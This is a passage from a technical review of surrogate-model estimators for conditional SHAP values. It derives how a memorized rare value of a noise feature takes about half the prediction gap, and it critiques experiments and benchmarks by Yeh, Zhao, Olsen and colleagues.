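The noise feature gets less credit when the surrogate memorizes all three features than when it memorizes $x_3$ alone, even though five coalition values are then wrong instead of three. The *shapr* developers warn that errors in different coalitions can cancel out in the Shapley formula, as some do here, so a surrogate with a larger average error can give a better explanation.

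The size of the dataset determines which case is more realistic. A standard normal feature exceeds 3 only about once in 740 draws, so $x_1=3$ is itself rare. A dataset of 1,000 rows would have one or two rows beyond it, and a flexible surrogate could well memorize all three features. A dataset of 100,000 rows would have about 135, and only $x_3=10$ would still have no other rows near it. Yeh and colleagues simulated the example with datasets up to that size.

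Moderate smoothing doesn't remove the problem. Yeh and colleagues set up the example by placing a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the feature's own, around every row so that nearby rows can contribute to the estimate. At $x_3=10$, however, a row with $x_3=3$ has a weight about 44 billion times smaller than the outlier's, so the outlier still determines the result.

### The general rule: half the gap

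In both examples, when the surrogate memorizes only the noise feature, that feature gets exactly half the gap between the prediction and the average (5 out of 10, and 30 out of 60). Neither paper states this as a rule, but it follows from the Shapley formula in a few lines.

Suppose the model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate function of each feature, and that the features are independent. Let $a_j$ be the amount by which feature $j$ moves this prediction away from the average. The correct SHAP value of feature $j$ is then $a_j$, and the gap is

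$$G=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]=\sum_j a_j.$$

Now add a noise feature $z$ that the surrogate memorizes, and assume that all coalitions without $z$ have their correct values. Reveal the features in a random order. Each useful feature that comes before $z$ adds its normal amount $a_j$. When $z$ appears, the value jumps to the full prediction, so $z$ gets the amounts of all the features still to come, and those features get nothing. Any given feature is equally likely to come before or after $z$. On average,

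$$\phi_z=\frac12\sum_j a_j=\frac G2,\qquad \phi_j=\frac{a_j}{2}.$$

A noise feature gets half the gap no matter how many useful features there are, and each useful feature loses half its credit. With a hundred useful features, the noise feature would probably rank first.

The rule also covers partial memorization. Let $w$ be a number between 0 and 1, and suppose that adding $z$ to a coalition moves its value a fraction $w$ of the way from the correct value to $f(x)$. Because the Shapley formula is linear,

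$$\phi_z=\frac{w}{2}G,\qquad \phi_j=\Bigl(1-\frac w2\Bigr)a_j.$$

With $w=0.2$, the noise feature gets a tenth of the gap.

In practice, $w$ will probably vary between coalitions, because as more features are known, fewer rows are similar to the case being explained. In Yeh and colleagues' example, let $w_0$ be the strength when only $x_3$ is known and $w_1$ the strength when one useful feature is also known. The noise feature's share is then $w_0/3+w_1/6$. If $w_0$ is 0.1 and $w_1$ is 1, the share is 20%, or 12 of the 60 points. So a surrogate can pass a test that reveals only the noise feature and still give that feature substantial credit.

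A noise feature's share can exceed half the gap. Suppose the model multiplies two independent features that both average zero. The correct coalition value stays at zero until both are known. A memorized noise feature gets credit for the whole gap unless it comes last of the three in the ordering, so its share is two-thirds. Dependence between features can lower the share. If the model uses one feature and the dataset also contains an exact copy of it, the noise feature gets credit only when it comes before both, which happens in a third of the orderings.

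Several noise features can also have rare values in the same row. If an additive surrogate memorizes two of them, each gets a third of the gap, and the useful features together keep only a third of their credit.

The credit for noise has the same sign as the gap and is zero when the prediction equals the average, but the explanation can still be wrong in that case. Changing the second value in Yeh and colleagues' row from −3 to 3 makes the useful features contribute 30 and −30, so the prediction is 0. If the surrogate memorizes $x_3$, the noise feature correctly gets 0, but the other two get 15 and −15, so checking only the noise feature would miss the error.

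### Rows the surrogate has not seen

Analysts often want to explain new cases, which a surrogate can't have memorized because they were not in its training data.

Return to the model $f=10x_2$ and take a new case at (5.1, 1), with a prediction of 10. Suppose that the surrogate is accurate when $x_2$ is known, but that its value for $x_1$ alone is the average prediction over $k$ nearby rows. The predictions have a standard deviation of 10, so this average typically misses the correct value of 0 by $10/\sqrt k$, and the Shapley formula halves the error. The credit for $x_1$ therefore averages zero over many possible datasets, with a typical size in any one of them of

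$$\frac{5}{\sqrt k}.$$

The typical credit is 5 for one nearby row, about 1.3 for 15 rows and about 0.9 for 33. Counts of 15 and 33 are realistic for the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who use training sets of 15,379 and 32,561 rows and add a noise feature that takes a rare value about once in a thousand rows. Reducing the typical credit to 0.1 would take 2,500 nearby rows, or a dataset of 2.5 million rows if one in a thousand lies in the region.

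When the surrogate relies on a single nearby row, the noise feature's typical credit is the same as for the memorized outlier, but the explanation can look quite different. Suppose the nearest row is (5, −2), with a prediction of −20, and the surrogate returns −20 when only $x_1$ is known. The noise feature then gets −10 and $x_2$ gets 20, twice its correct credit. A new case at (5.1, 0), whose prediction is exactly average, would get −10 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, although both should be zero. If the surrogate had memorized this new case instead, the noise feature would get no credit, because the prediction doesn't differ from the average.

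The difference between training rows and new rows shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. A training row's own prediction is one of the $k$ being averaged, so its memorization strength is $w=1/k$ on average, and the other $k-1$ rows add random error. The table shows the resulting mean credit for $x_1$, plus or minus one standard deviation, over possible datasets when the prediction is 10.

| Rows in the average | Training row | New row |
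|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ± 0 | 0 ± 5 |
| 15 | 0.33 ± 1.25 | 0 ± 1.29 |
| 33 | 0.15 ± 0.86 | 0 ± 0.87 |

With 15 rows, most of the error in both cases already comes from rows outside the training set, so excluding the training rows would do little to protect an analysis from that error.

The half-the-gap rule has a counterpart for new rows in models with any number of features. Assume again that the model is additive and the features are independent. Assume also that the surrogate handles the known features correctly and, whenever $z$ is known, estimates the effects of the unknown ones by averaging them over the same $k$ rows. If $\bar G$ is the average gap among those rows and $\bar a_j$ their average effect from feature $j$, then

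$$\phi_z=\frac{\bar G}{2},\qquad \phi_j=a_j-\frac{\bar a_j}{2}.$$

The noise feature gets credit equal to half the gap of the neighboring rows, whatever the prediction for the new case. A memorized row's only neighbor is itself, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

New cases with the same neighbors all get the same credit for noise. In the example with (5, −2) as the nearest row, every new case near $x_1=5$ gets −10 for $x_1$, so averaging over a hundred such cases does not reduce the error. An analyst who plots SHAP values against $x_1$ would see a consistent negative effect at high values and could easily mistake it for a real pattern. By contrast, each memorized training row gets half its own gap, which is positive for some rows and negative for others, so the average tends toward zero as the number of rows grows.

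The effective $k$ can stay close to 1 even in a large dataset if the new case lies beyond all the training rows. Suppose a surrogate weights rows with a Gaussian curve of standard deviation 1, the case has $x_3=10$, and the two largest values of $x_3in the dataset are 3.2 and 3.0. Both rows are far from the case, but the row at 3.2 gets four times the weight of the row at 3.0.

Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, ran a simulation where the correct conditional SHAP values were known and found, as expected, that errors were largest for the rows furthest from the center of the training data. The training set had 1,000 rows with eight correlated Gaussian features, and the explanations were for 250 new rows. Mostly the same rows were difficult for every method, including those that correctly assumed a Gaussian distribution, though those methods made smaller errors.

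All eight features affected the outcome, so the simulation measured general inaccuracy rather than credit given to irrelevant features. Errors were also larger for predictions far from the average, which Olsen attributes to the larger SHAP values there. Most methods still identified the most influential features in the three cases that Olsen plotted, so the ranking may be roughly correct even when the individual values are unreliable.

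### Why the SHAP values still add up

SHAP values should sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so this sum is a natural check. All three explanations of Yeh and colleagues' row pass it, because 30 + 30 + 0, 15 + 15 + 30 and 20 + 20 + 20 each equal 60.

The reason is that the intermediate coalition values cancel. If $x_1$ comes first and $x_2$ second, their contributions sum to

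$$\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr]+\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})\bigr]=v(\{1,2\})-v(\emptyset).$$

The value for $x_1$ alone is added once and subtracted once, so it has no effect on the total. The same happens in every order and with any number of features. If the surrogate in Zhao and colleagues' example returned 1,000 for $x_1$ alone, the SHAP values would be 500 and −490, which still sum to 10.

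The sum of the SHAP values depends only on the values of the full and empty coalitions, and the usual procedure doesn't take either from the surrogate. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) sets the full coalition's value to the original model's prediction and estimates the empty coalition's value with the average outcome in the training data. In *shapr*, the user supplies the average. The package calculates SHAP values by a weighted regression on the coalition values, giving the full and empty coalitions a very large weight, such as a million. The SHAP values therefore add up almost exactly to the difference between the prediction and the average, however inaccurate the surrogate is.

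Fixing the two ends can also give credit to a noise feature when data are plentiful. Suppose a surrogate has structural bias because it is too simple. It returns 8 instead of 10 when only $x_2$ is known, but is correct when only $x_1$ is known. If $x_1$ comes second, the value rises from the surrogate's 8 to the original model's 10, and $x_1$ gets the missing 2 points. It gets 0 if it comes first, so its SHAP value is the average, 1.

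An implementation could instead take the values of the full and empty coalitions from the surrogate. Comparing the sum of the SHAP values with the original model's gap between those coalitions would then test the surrogate, but on only two of the eight coalitions in Yeh and colleagues' example, and two of 1,024 with ten features. A surrogate that memorized the row would pass, because its output for the complete row would be correct.

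## Controlled experiments with a feature known to be irrelevant

The hand calculations assume that a surrogate has memorized a rare value, and only experiments can show whether trained surrogates do this. A noise feature makes the result easy to judge, because its correct SHAP value is zero even when nobody knows the correct values for the other features. Yeh and colleagues tested surrogate SHAP this way on simulated data in 2022, and Zhao and colleagues did so on real data in 2024.

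### A noise feature with rare values

Zhao and colleagues trained an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on each of two public datasets. Bike Sharing contains hourly counts of bike rentals from 2011 and 2012, with 11 features such as the hour, month and temperature, and the model predicts the number of rentals. Census Income contains records of adults from a 1994 census, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.

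They then gave every row a new feature, $z$, drawn independently of the rest of the row. Its value came from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 with probability 0.999, or 10 otherwise. They trained a surrogate on the full training set, including $z$, and used it to explain 100 predictions with a common value of $z$ and 100 with a rare one. For each group, they averaged the absolute SHAP values of every feature.

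In both datasets, the noise feature $z$ got high importance in the group with rare values. The group with common values is the control. A surrogate that was poor everywhere would credit $z$ in both groups, so a difference between them suggests that the rare values are the cause.

The correct credit for $z$ is zero only if the original model ignores $z$. Zhao and colleagues mention only that $z$ is independent of the other features. The natural reading of their description is that they trained the xgBoost models without $z$ and added it only for the surrogate, in which case the original models do ignore it.

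The training sets sound large, but very few of their rows have a rare $z$.

| | Bike Sharing | Census Income |
|---|---|---|
| Training rows | 15,379 | 32,561 |
| Expected rows with a rare $z$ | 15 | 33 |
| Expected rows with $z$ between 9.5 and 10.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Expected rows with $z$ between 11.5 and 12.5 | 1 | 2 |

The rare rows also lie far from all the others. In the Bike Sharing training set, the largest common value would be about 4 and the smallest rare value about 8, so a tree could separate the two groups with a single split. A surrogate that made only that split would average over about 15 rows, while one that also treated 10 and 12 differently would rely on far fewer.

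The size of the credit appears only in a plot, and the text calls it "high" without giving a number. The earlier rule for new rows gives an idea of what to expect. If the model's predictions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the surrogate averages over $k$ rows whenever $z$ is known, the typical credit for $z$ is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt k}.$$

With 15 rows, this is $0.13\sigma$. If 11 features contributed equally to the predictions, each would have a typical SHAP value of $\sigma/\sqrt{11}$, or $0.30\sigma$. The noise feature $z$ would then get less than half as much credit as a real feature, and would match one only if the surrogate relied on just three rows or so. The rule assumes independent features, and some features in the bike data are strongly correlated. Still, the calculation suggests that a surrogate that only lumps the rare rows together would give $z$ moderate credit.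 If $z$ ranked near the top, the surrogate was probably fitting individual rows.

The source of the 100 predictions with a rare $z$ is also unclear. The test sets have 2,000 and 4,000 rows, so only about two and four rows would have a rare value. Even the training and test sets together would contain only about 17 and 37 such rows. Zhao and colleagues must therefore have assigned new rare values to existing rows or used some rows more than once, and they don't say which.

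Assigning new values is legitimate, but that choice affects whether the experiment measured memorization of a row's own prediction or the influence of neighboring rows. The sign of the credit would help distinguish the two, but averaging absolute values discards it.

The 100 explanations all depend on the same 15 or 33 training rows and, going by the description, on one trained surrogate per dataset, so they aren't 100 separate tests. If the predictions for those rows happened to average close to the overall mean, the noise feature could get little credit in all 100 explanations, whereas it could get a lot with another draw of $z$. The effect appeared in both datasets, which makes a fluke less likely, but only repeated draws and retraining would show how much the credit varies.

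### How the error changes with the number of rows

Zhao and colleagues also measured how quickly the values from different versions of SHAP converge as the dataset grows. They calculated SHAP values from random sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rows and compared them with the values that the same method gives from the full training set. They estimated observation bias as the average absolute difference over 100 predictions and all features.

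The comparison covered surrogate SHAP, marginal SHAP, baseline SHAP (which uses one fixed baseline row), and two variants that fill in each unknown feature independently of the others. One variant draws values from the feature's own distribution and the other from a uniform distribution.

Baseline SHAP showed no observation bias at any number of rows. Marginal SHAP and the two variants stabilized by 1,000 rows. Surrogate SHAP was far more sensitive to the number of rows, and on Census Income its error at 10,000 rows was still much larger than that of the other methods.

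The difference arises because marginal SHAP averages over every row in the set for every coalition, however unusual the known values are. With 1,000 rows, the standard error of such an average is only about 3% of the standard deviation of the values averaged. A surrogate has to learn from the far fewer rows that resemble the case being explained.

The experiment leaves out structural bias, so baseline SHAP's perfect score doesn't show that it is accurate. In a separate test by the same group, surrogate SHAP shared credit between strongly correlated features better than the other methods did.

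Zhao and colleagues had no unlimited dataset to serve as a reference and acknowledge that they used the full training set in its place. The substitution affects the two datasets differently. Suppose that the smaller sets were random subsets of the training set, and take the simplest estimator, an average over $N$ of the $M$ training rows. The variance of its difference from the full average is

$$\sigma^2\Bigl(\frac1N-\frac1M\Bigr),$$

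where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the values being averaged. The variance of its true error is $\sigma^2/N$. The test therefore shows only a fraction $\sqrt{1-N/M}$ of the typical error. At 10,000 rows this fraction is 59% for Bike Sharing and 83% for Census Income, because 10,000 rows make up most of the first training set and less than a third of the second. A surrogate is more complicated than an average, but the same overlap would make its error look smaller on Bike Sharing.

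Another effect could make the surrogate look worse than it is. Neural networks usually start from random weights, so two networks trained on the same rows give somewhat different outputs. If the surrogate was a neural network, the measure would count this difference as observation bias. The other four methods have no training step, so this doesn't affect them. Zhao and colleagues discuss surrogates as neural networks in their theory, but they don't say what kind of surrogate they used in the experiments, how large it was or how they limited overfitting.

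A smaller problem is that the printed formula for the average sums ten predictions but divides by 100, which is probably a misprint. If the average was calculated that way, the reported errors would be about a tenth of their real size for every method, and the ranking would stay the same.

The sample-size test didn't include the noise feature. It shows that surrogate SHAP needs more rows than the other methods to give stable results, but not which features gain or lose credit when there are too few rows. Zhao and colleagues expect this sensitivity to sample size to be worse in data with many features, but both of their datasets have fewer than 20, so they didn't test this.

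### A simulation with a single outlier

Yeh and colleagues simulated their example with the model $10x_1-10x_2$ and the outlying row (3, −3, 10), varying the dataset size from 10 to 100,000 rows. Their surrogate was a nearest-neighbor regression with a Gaussian kernel, which averages the targets of nearby rows and gives closer rows more weight.

They report the credit for the irrelevant feature $x_3$ divided by the average credit for $x_1$ and $x_2$. The correct ratio is 0. The three SHAP values sum to about 60, so a ratio of $r$ means that $x_3$ gets about

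$$\frac{60r}{2+r}$$

points, which is 20 for a ratio of 1 and 30 for a ratio of 2. They cut their plot off at a ratio of 3, or 36 points, so the size of any larger error is unknown.

With about 1,000 rows, the surrogate gave the irrelevant feature more credit than the real features got on average (a ratio above 1), and it still did with 100,000 rows. The empirical estimator gave all three features the same credit.

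The simulation is an extreme case, so it is limited evidence that more data doesn't help. A standard normal feature reaches 10 about once in $10^{23}$ draws, and the largest of 100,000 draws is typically a little over 4, so adding rows never produced another value near the outlier. The outlier resembles a data-entry error or a freak measurement more than a rare value that recurs. In Zhao and colleagues' design, a dataset of 100,000 rows would have about 100 rows in the rare group, and a surrogate could average over them.

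Yeh and colleagues describe the surrogate's ratio as converging to 1 and cite their Proposition 1, by which a sufficiently flexible surrogate approaches the empirical estimator. A ratio of 1 requires the surrogate to memorize all three features, though, and a nearest-neighbor average doesn't do that at ordinary values. Suppose it averages $k$ rows there, including the outlier itself, and the dataset is large enough for the other $k-1$ to be close matches. When $x_3$ is known, the outlier still outweighs everything else. Working through the Shapley formula gives a limiting ratio of

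$$\frac{6k-2}{3k+1}.$$

This value is 1 for one neighbor, 1.75 for five and almost 2 for many. More smoothing at ordinary values makes the irrelevant feature look more important relative to the others, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ no longer get extra credit from memorization. Yeh and colleagues don't report the number of neighbors or the kernel width, so it's hard to tell whether their surrogate would have reached 1.

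They also tried a method that builds a smooth distribution from the data and averages the model's predictions over samples from it. Its ratio was above 1 with about 1,000 rows but fell to nearly 0 beyond 10,000, and they recommend it over the surrogate for continuous data. This improvement is puzzling because an exact calculation would give $x_3$ a large share if the outlier is in the dataset, as the equal split from the empirical estimator implies. At $x_3=10$ in the smoothed distribution, the outlier would still outweigh 100,000 other rows combined by about a million to one. The low ratio may therefore come from the way they drew or weighted the samples, so it is weak evidence that the method handles outliers well.

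Baseline SHAP and marginal SHAP gave $x_3$ little importance even with ten rows, as they must when the original model ignores it. Yeh and colleagues propose a method that multiplies each prediction by an estimate of how common such an input is, and it also gave $x_3$ little importance.

### Overfitting in a neural surrogate

The simulation didn't include a neural network, which might smooth over an isolated row. The most specific evidence on neural surrogates comes from the census surrogate that Yeh and colleagues trained, whose validation loss (0.0278) exceeded its training loss (0.0136) by 0.0142. That gap is far larger than the margin of 0.001 they report for each figure.

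The gap also gives a rough upper limit on the errors in the surrogate's coalition values. A perfect surrogate would have about the same loss on both sets of rows. If the trained surrogate fits the training rows at least as closely as a perfect one would, then a perfect surrogate's loss is at least 0.0136, and errors in the coalition values account for at most 0.0142 of the validation loss. The square root of 0.0142 is about 0.12, so if the targets are predicted probabilities, the typical error in a coalition value is 12 percentage points or less.

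An error near that limit would be serious for a model whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. The true average error could be much lower, and the error in sparse regions could be higher. This experiment had no noise feature, so we can't tell how much of the error became credit for irrelevant features. The noise-feature test by Zhao and colleagues used the same census data and did measure that credit, but without details of their surrogate we can't link the credit to a particular amount of overfitting.

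### Replications in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of either noise-feature experiment in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent test is in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. It covers many more kinds of surrogate, including random forests, neural networks and TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It uses simulated data with known SHAP values, which avoids the problem of a reference estimated from a finite sample, and census data with 30,000 training rows.

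However, all eight features in the simulation affect the outcome, and the error for each row is an average over all of them. An irrelevant feature with rare values could behave differently. The researchers also tried training sets of 100 and 5,000 rows instead of 1,000 and reached similar conclusions about which methods do best overall. This doesn't contradict the finding that surrogate SHAP is sensitive to the number of rows.

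Two later works on the problem come from the group that ran the 2024 experiments, so neither is independent of the original study. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) cites the first, a follow-up by the same four researchers on correcting biases in Shapley attributions. The second is Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Informative Machine Learning Model Explanation Techniques* (2025), which combines the error analysis with methods for making explanations more informative and harder to manipulate.

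A replication would need little new software, since *shapr* already includes surrogate SHAP. If researchers simulated data with known SHAP values, they would not have to estimate a reference. They could also vary the share of rare rows and the type of surrogate, redraw the noise feature many times, and report results for training rows and new rows separately.

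## Benchmarks comparing surrogates with other estimators

A surrogate is one of several ways to estimate the expected predictions that conditional SHAP needs, and all of them rely on finite data. Olsen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 20 methods on simulated data and four real datasets.

### Six classes of method

| Class | How it estimates the value of a coalition |
|---|---|
| Independence | Fills in the unknown features from random training rows, as marginal SHAP does |
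| Empirical | Fills them in from training rows that resemble the case on the known features |
| Parametric | Assumes a family of distributions, such as the Gaussian, and draws the unknown features from it |
| Generative | Learns the distribution with trees or a neural network and draws from that |
| Separate regression | Trains a new model for each coalition to predict the original model's output |
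| Surrogate regression | Trains one model to do this for all coalitions |

The first four classes average the original model's predictions over up to 250 completed versions of the case.

In their simulations, Olsen and colleagues used eight Gaussian features, 1,000 training rows and 250 test rows, as in Olsen's study of outlying rows. The correlation between neighboring features was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The outcome followed one of seven formulas, from a linear one to ones with curved effects and interactions. Since they knew the distribution, they could calculate the correct SHAP values as precisely as they liked. They scored each method by the absolute difference between its SHAP values and the correct ones, averaged over all features and test rows.

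### Rankings on simulated data

When the features were correlated, the parametric methods usually ranked first. Most of them assumed a Gaussian distribution or something close to it, which gave them an advantage because the data were Gaussian. When Olsen and colleagues switched to the skewed, heavy-tailed Burr distribution, the method that assumed a Burr distribution performed best and the Gaussian one did worse.

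Among the methods that didn't assume a distribution, the generative ones generally did best at low and moderate correlations. At a correlation of 0.9, the better separate regressions outperformed them. Surrogates mostly did worse, and on the linear formula with correlated features, they and the independence approach were among the least precise methods.

The exception was the linear formula with uncorrelated features, where a linear surrogate tied for first with a method called ctree. The surrogate did well there because, when features are independent, a feature's correct coefficient is the same in every coalition, so one model can estimate it from all coalitions at once.

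ctree's success is more relevant to noise features. For each coalition, ctree builds a tree that splits the training rows on a known feature only if a significance test shows an association between that feature and the unknown ones. It then draws the unknown values from the rows in the same leaf as the case being explained. A noise feature has no such association, so the tree should split on it only by chance. If the tree has no splits, ctree averages over the whole training set, however rare the noise value is.

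Olsen and colleagues repeated the simulations with 100 and 5,000 training rows, and some with 20,000. The ranking hardly changed, except that the independence method did relatively better with 100 rows and worse with the larger sets, as one would expect, since it doesn't learn dependence between features. Errors tended to fall with more rows, but the original model was retrained each time, so the error scores describe explanations of different models. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' test, the experiment therefore doesn't measure observation bias.

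### One surrogate or a separate regression for each coalition

Separate regression trains one model for every coalition except the empty and full ones, which means 254 models for eight features and 16,382 for 14. A surrogate replaces them with one model, but its training data can become very large. The general version in the study makes a masked copy of every row for every coalition, which turns 30,000 census records into 491 million rows, and it ran out of memory on that dataset. Neural surrogates avoid this problem by drawing coalitions at random during training.

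Olsen and colleagues used five kinds of regression both as surrogates and as separate regressions, which allows a fairly direct comparison. They couldn't calculate correct SHAP values on the real data, so they used Frye and colleagues' measure, the average squared error on test rows. Even a perfect method would not reach zero on this measure. The comparison has 20 pairs of scores, counting two versions of the abalone data separately and leaving out the census data, where these surrogates didn't run. The separate regressions had the lower error in 19 pairs and tied in the other.

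The difference was largest for simple models. On the abalone measurements, a linear model scored 1.684 with separate regressions and 2.912 as a surrogate, while a random forest scored 1.239 and 1.281. The linear surrogate must use the same coefficient for a feature in every coalition. Suppose the original model returns $x_1$, and $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the right coefficient for $x_2$ is 0.9 when $x_1$ is unknown and 0 when $x_1$ is known. No single coefficient fits both cases, so the surrogate has a structural bias that more data wouldn't remove. A random forest can use the markers for known features to treat the two cases differently.

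These scores don't show which design gives less credit to noise, because errors that are the same with and without the noise feature in a coalition cancel out. Two separately trained models are less likely to make the same error, so separate regressions could have smaller errors on average and still give a noise feature more credit. Olsen and colleagues found that lower errors in coalition values generally went with lower errors in SHAP values, but all the features in their simulations affected the outcome.

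### Results on real data

The table shows the squared-error scores for some of the methods. VAEAC is a generative neural network that can fill in any set of unknown features.

| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 | Red wine, 11 | Census, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Best separate regression | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
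| Best surrogate | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.085 | 0.045 |

A neural surrogate tied for first place on the abalone data, but on the census data both neural surrogates did worse than assuming independence. The better one scored 0.045, and the one modeled on Frye and colleagues' design scored 0.085.

The census scores give a lower limit on the surrogates' errors. Each score is the mean squared error in the coalition values plus a constant that is the same for all methods. The best method scored 0.026, so the constant is at most about 0.026. The weaker surrogate's mean squared error is therefore at least 0.059. Because the original model predicts a probability, this means a typical (root-mean-square) error of at least 24 percentage points. For the better surrogate, the limit is about 14 points. These figures are approximate because the test set had only 162 people.

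Frye and colleagues found the opposite on census data, where their surrogate beat both a generative network and the independence assumption. Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement. Frye and colleagues chose the largest of three network sizes by validation loss, while Olsen and colleagues used the middle size on the real datasets and skipped the tuning to save time. VAEAC is also an improved version of the kind of generative network Frye and colleagues used. The score doesn't distinguish overfitting from a network that is too small or that stopped training too early, so the poor census result alone is not evidence of observation bias.

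Olsen and colleagues recommend the independence method when features are almost independent, and a parametric method when its assumption is nearly right. Otherwise they suggest a generative method or a separate regression of the same form as the original model, such as a random forest to explain a random forest. They think surrogates can be useful when there are too many features to train a model for each coalition, though they expect accuracy to fall in that case too.

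Regression methods can also be faster. In one simulation, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes of processor time to explain 250 rows, most of it spent running the original model. The neural surrogates took about 7.5 and 14 hours to train, but then explained all 250 rows in two seconds. The best separate regression took less than two minutes for training and explanation combined.

### Tabular foundation models

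Separate regression was too slow for large neural networks because each coalition needed its own training run. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, published in February 2026, avoids this training by using TabPFN. TabPFN takes a table of training rows, their targets and some new rows as a single input, and returns predictions for the new rows without changing its weights. To estimate each coalition's value, the researchers delete the columns of the unknown features and use the original model's predictions as the targets.

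The study uses the same real datasets, test rows and simulation design as Olsen and colleagues, and has the same lead author. In the simulation, TabPFN was the best regression method, but the parametric methods did better, as did the generative ones when the features were uncorrelated. On the real data, TabPFN's best scores with separate regression were 1.135 for abalone, 0.125 for diabetes, 0.129 for red wine and 0.029 for the census. The abalone and diabetes scores beat those of every earlier method.

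The study describes TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based methods on the other two datasets. That description fits the census results, but on red wine the best random forest scored 0.071, and some versions of TabPFN did no better than independence, at 0.145. The original model for red wine was a random forest, whose predictions change in steps. The researchers expected TabPFN to do worse on such models, which is consistent with the earlier advice to match the form of the original model.

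TabPFN was much faster than the slowest alternatives. On the version of the abalone data that includes sex, it took about four minutes, compared with almost 12 hours for VAEAC. On the census data, it took about 11 hours with one pass per coalition and three days with eight passes, compared with 35 days for the best separate regression method. These times are not directly comparable because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the older methods ran on ordinary processors.

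TabPFN was also tested as a surrogate. It did badly when it was given complete training rows and the unknown features were marked as missing only in the case to be explained, with one version scoring 6.5 on the abalone data. The suggested explanation is that its pretraining contained few tables with whole columns missing. It improved when the training rows were masked too, but the input was limited to 50,000 rows, which left only about three rows per coalition for the census data. It still scored between 0.031 and 0.033 there, not far behind the separate version, so it must have carried over a lot of information from one coalition to another.

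### The energy-based estimator and the conditional expectation network

*Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a generative method called EmSHAP. One network assigns an energy to each combination of feature values, with lower energy for likelier combinations. Turning energies into probabilities requires a sum over all possible values of the unknown features. This sum is too large to compute, so EmSHAP estimates it from likely values that a second network generates. During training, the share of hidden features rises from 20% to 80% so that the networks start with easy cases. EmSHAP then averages the original model's predictions over values drawn from the learned distribution.

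They prove that the expected error of a coalition value is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2K}}+\varepsilon,$$

where $K$ is the number of draws and the original model's output lies between 0 and 1. With 250 draws, the first term is about 0.08. The second term depends on how far the learned distribution is from the true one, and the proof assumes that this difference is small everywhere. The number of training rows doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound offers no protection in a sparse region, where the assumption is most doubtful.

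EmSHAP had the best scores of six methods on digit images, questions, census records and transformer temperatures. The scores measure how quickly the original model's output recovers when features replace background values in order of their SHAP values, and how quickly it falls when those features are removed. This tests whether the feature ranking matches the model's behavior, but a method can score well without giving correct conditional SHAP values.

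FastSHAP was the only competitor with a surrogate, and EmSHAP beat it on all four datasets. FastSHAP's second network may account for some of the difference, so the result is weak evidence about the surrogate itself. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that EmSHAP may not suit small samples and has no built-in way to handle outliers.

Richman and Wüthrich's conditional expectation network is a neural surrogate that marks unknown features differently. A marker far outside the data made training harder, so they replace unknown features with the values of an ordinary row whose prediction is within 0.1% of the average. When every feature is hidden, the input is that whole row, and the correct output is the average, which is almost exactly what the original model predicts for it. If the original model is a network of the same design, the surrogate's training starts from the original model's weights.

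The surrogate was tested on 678,007 French motor insurance records, with a model that predicts how often a driver makes a claim. With all features known, the surrogate's loss on test data was 23.847, compared with 23.849 for the original model. With all features hidden, its output matched the average almost exactly. When its output was plotted with only the driver's age or only the no-claims level known, the curves closely followed the average predictions for each age and level.

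These checks cover four of the 512 coalitions possible with nine features. The two with loss figures are the full and empty coalitions. The training procedure specifically calibrates these two, and their correct values are easy to obtain without a surrogate. The age curve is a better test, but the average it is compared with is unreliable at ages with few drivers. Richman and Wüthrich mention sparse data as a difficulty for methods that simulate the unknown features. They don't test whether their network avoids this difficulty, or compare its accuracy with that of other conditional estimators.

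### What an average error hides

None of the four studies reports errors separately for sparse regions or measures the credit given to a feature known to be irrelevant. Olsen and colleagues and the TabPFN study plot the spread of errors across the simulated test rows. A few very bad explanations would be visible in these plots, but their location in the data would not. Lu and colleagues test robustness to corrupted inputs by adding noise to images and altering the transformer data to mislead the model, but they don't test robustness to a shortage of similar rows.

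Average error over test rows can rank methods in the wrong order for rare cases, for much the same reason that validation loss can fail to reveal a surrogate's errors there. Suppose that a model has eight features and that 0.1% of cases lie in a sparse region. Method A has an average error of 0.10 per SHAP value in ordinary cases. In the sparse region, it gives a useful feature 5 points too little credit and a noise feature 5 points too much, so its average error over the eight features is 1.25. Method B has an average error of 0.12 everywhere. Over all test rows, A averages about 0.101 and ranks ahead of B, although its error in the sparse region is about ten times as large.

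| | Ordinary cases | Sparse region | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.101 |
| Method B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.120 |

Method A ranks first, although its average error in the sparse region is ten times that of method B. Method A would have to shift about 80 points of credit to the noise feature before the ranking changed. A random test set may also contain no rows from that region, which would happen 78% of the time with 250 rows and 85% of the time with the 162 census rows.

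The Gaussian simulations also contain few extreme values. The largest of the 2,000 feature values in a test set would typically be about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean, whereas the noise feature in Zhao and colleagues' experiment took values around 10.

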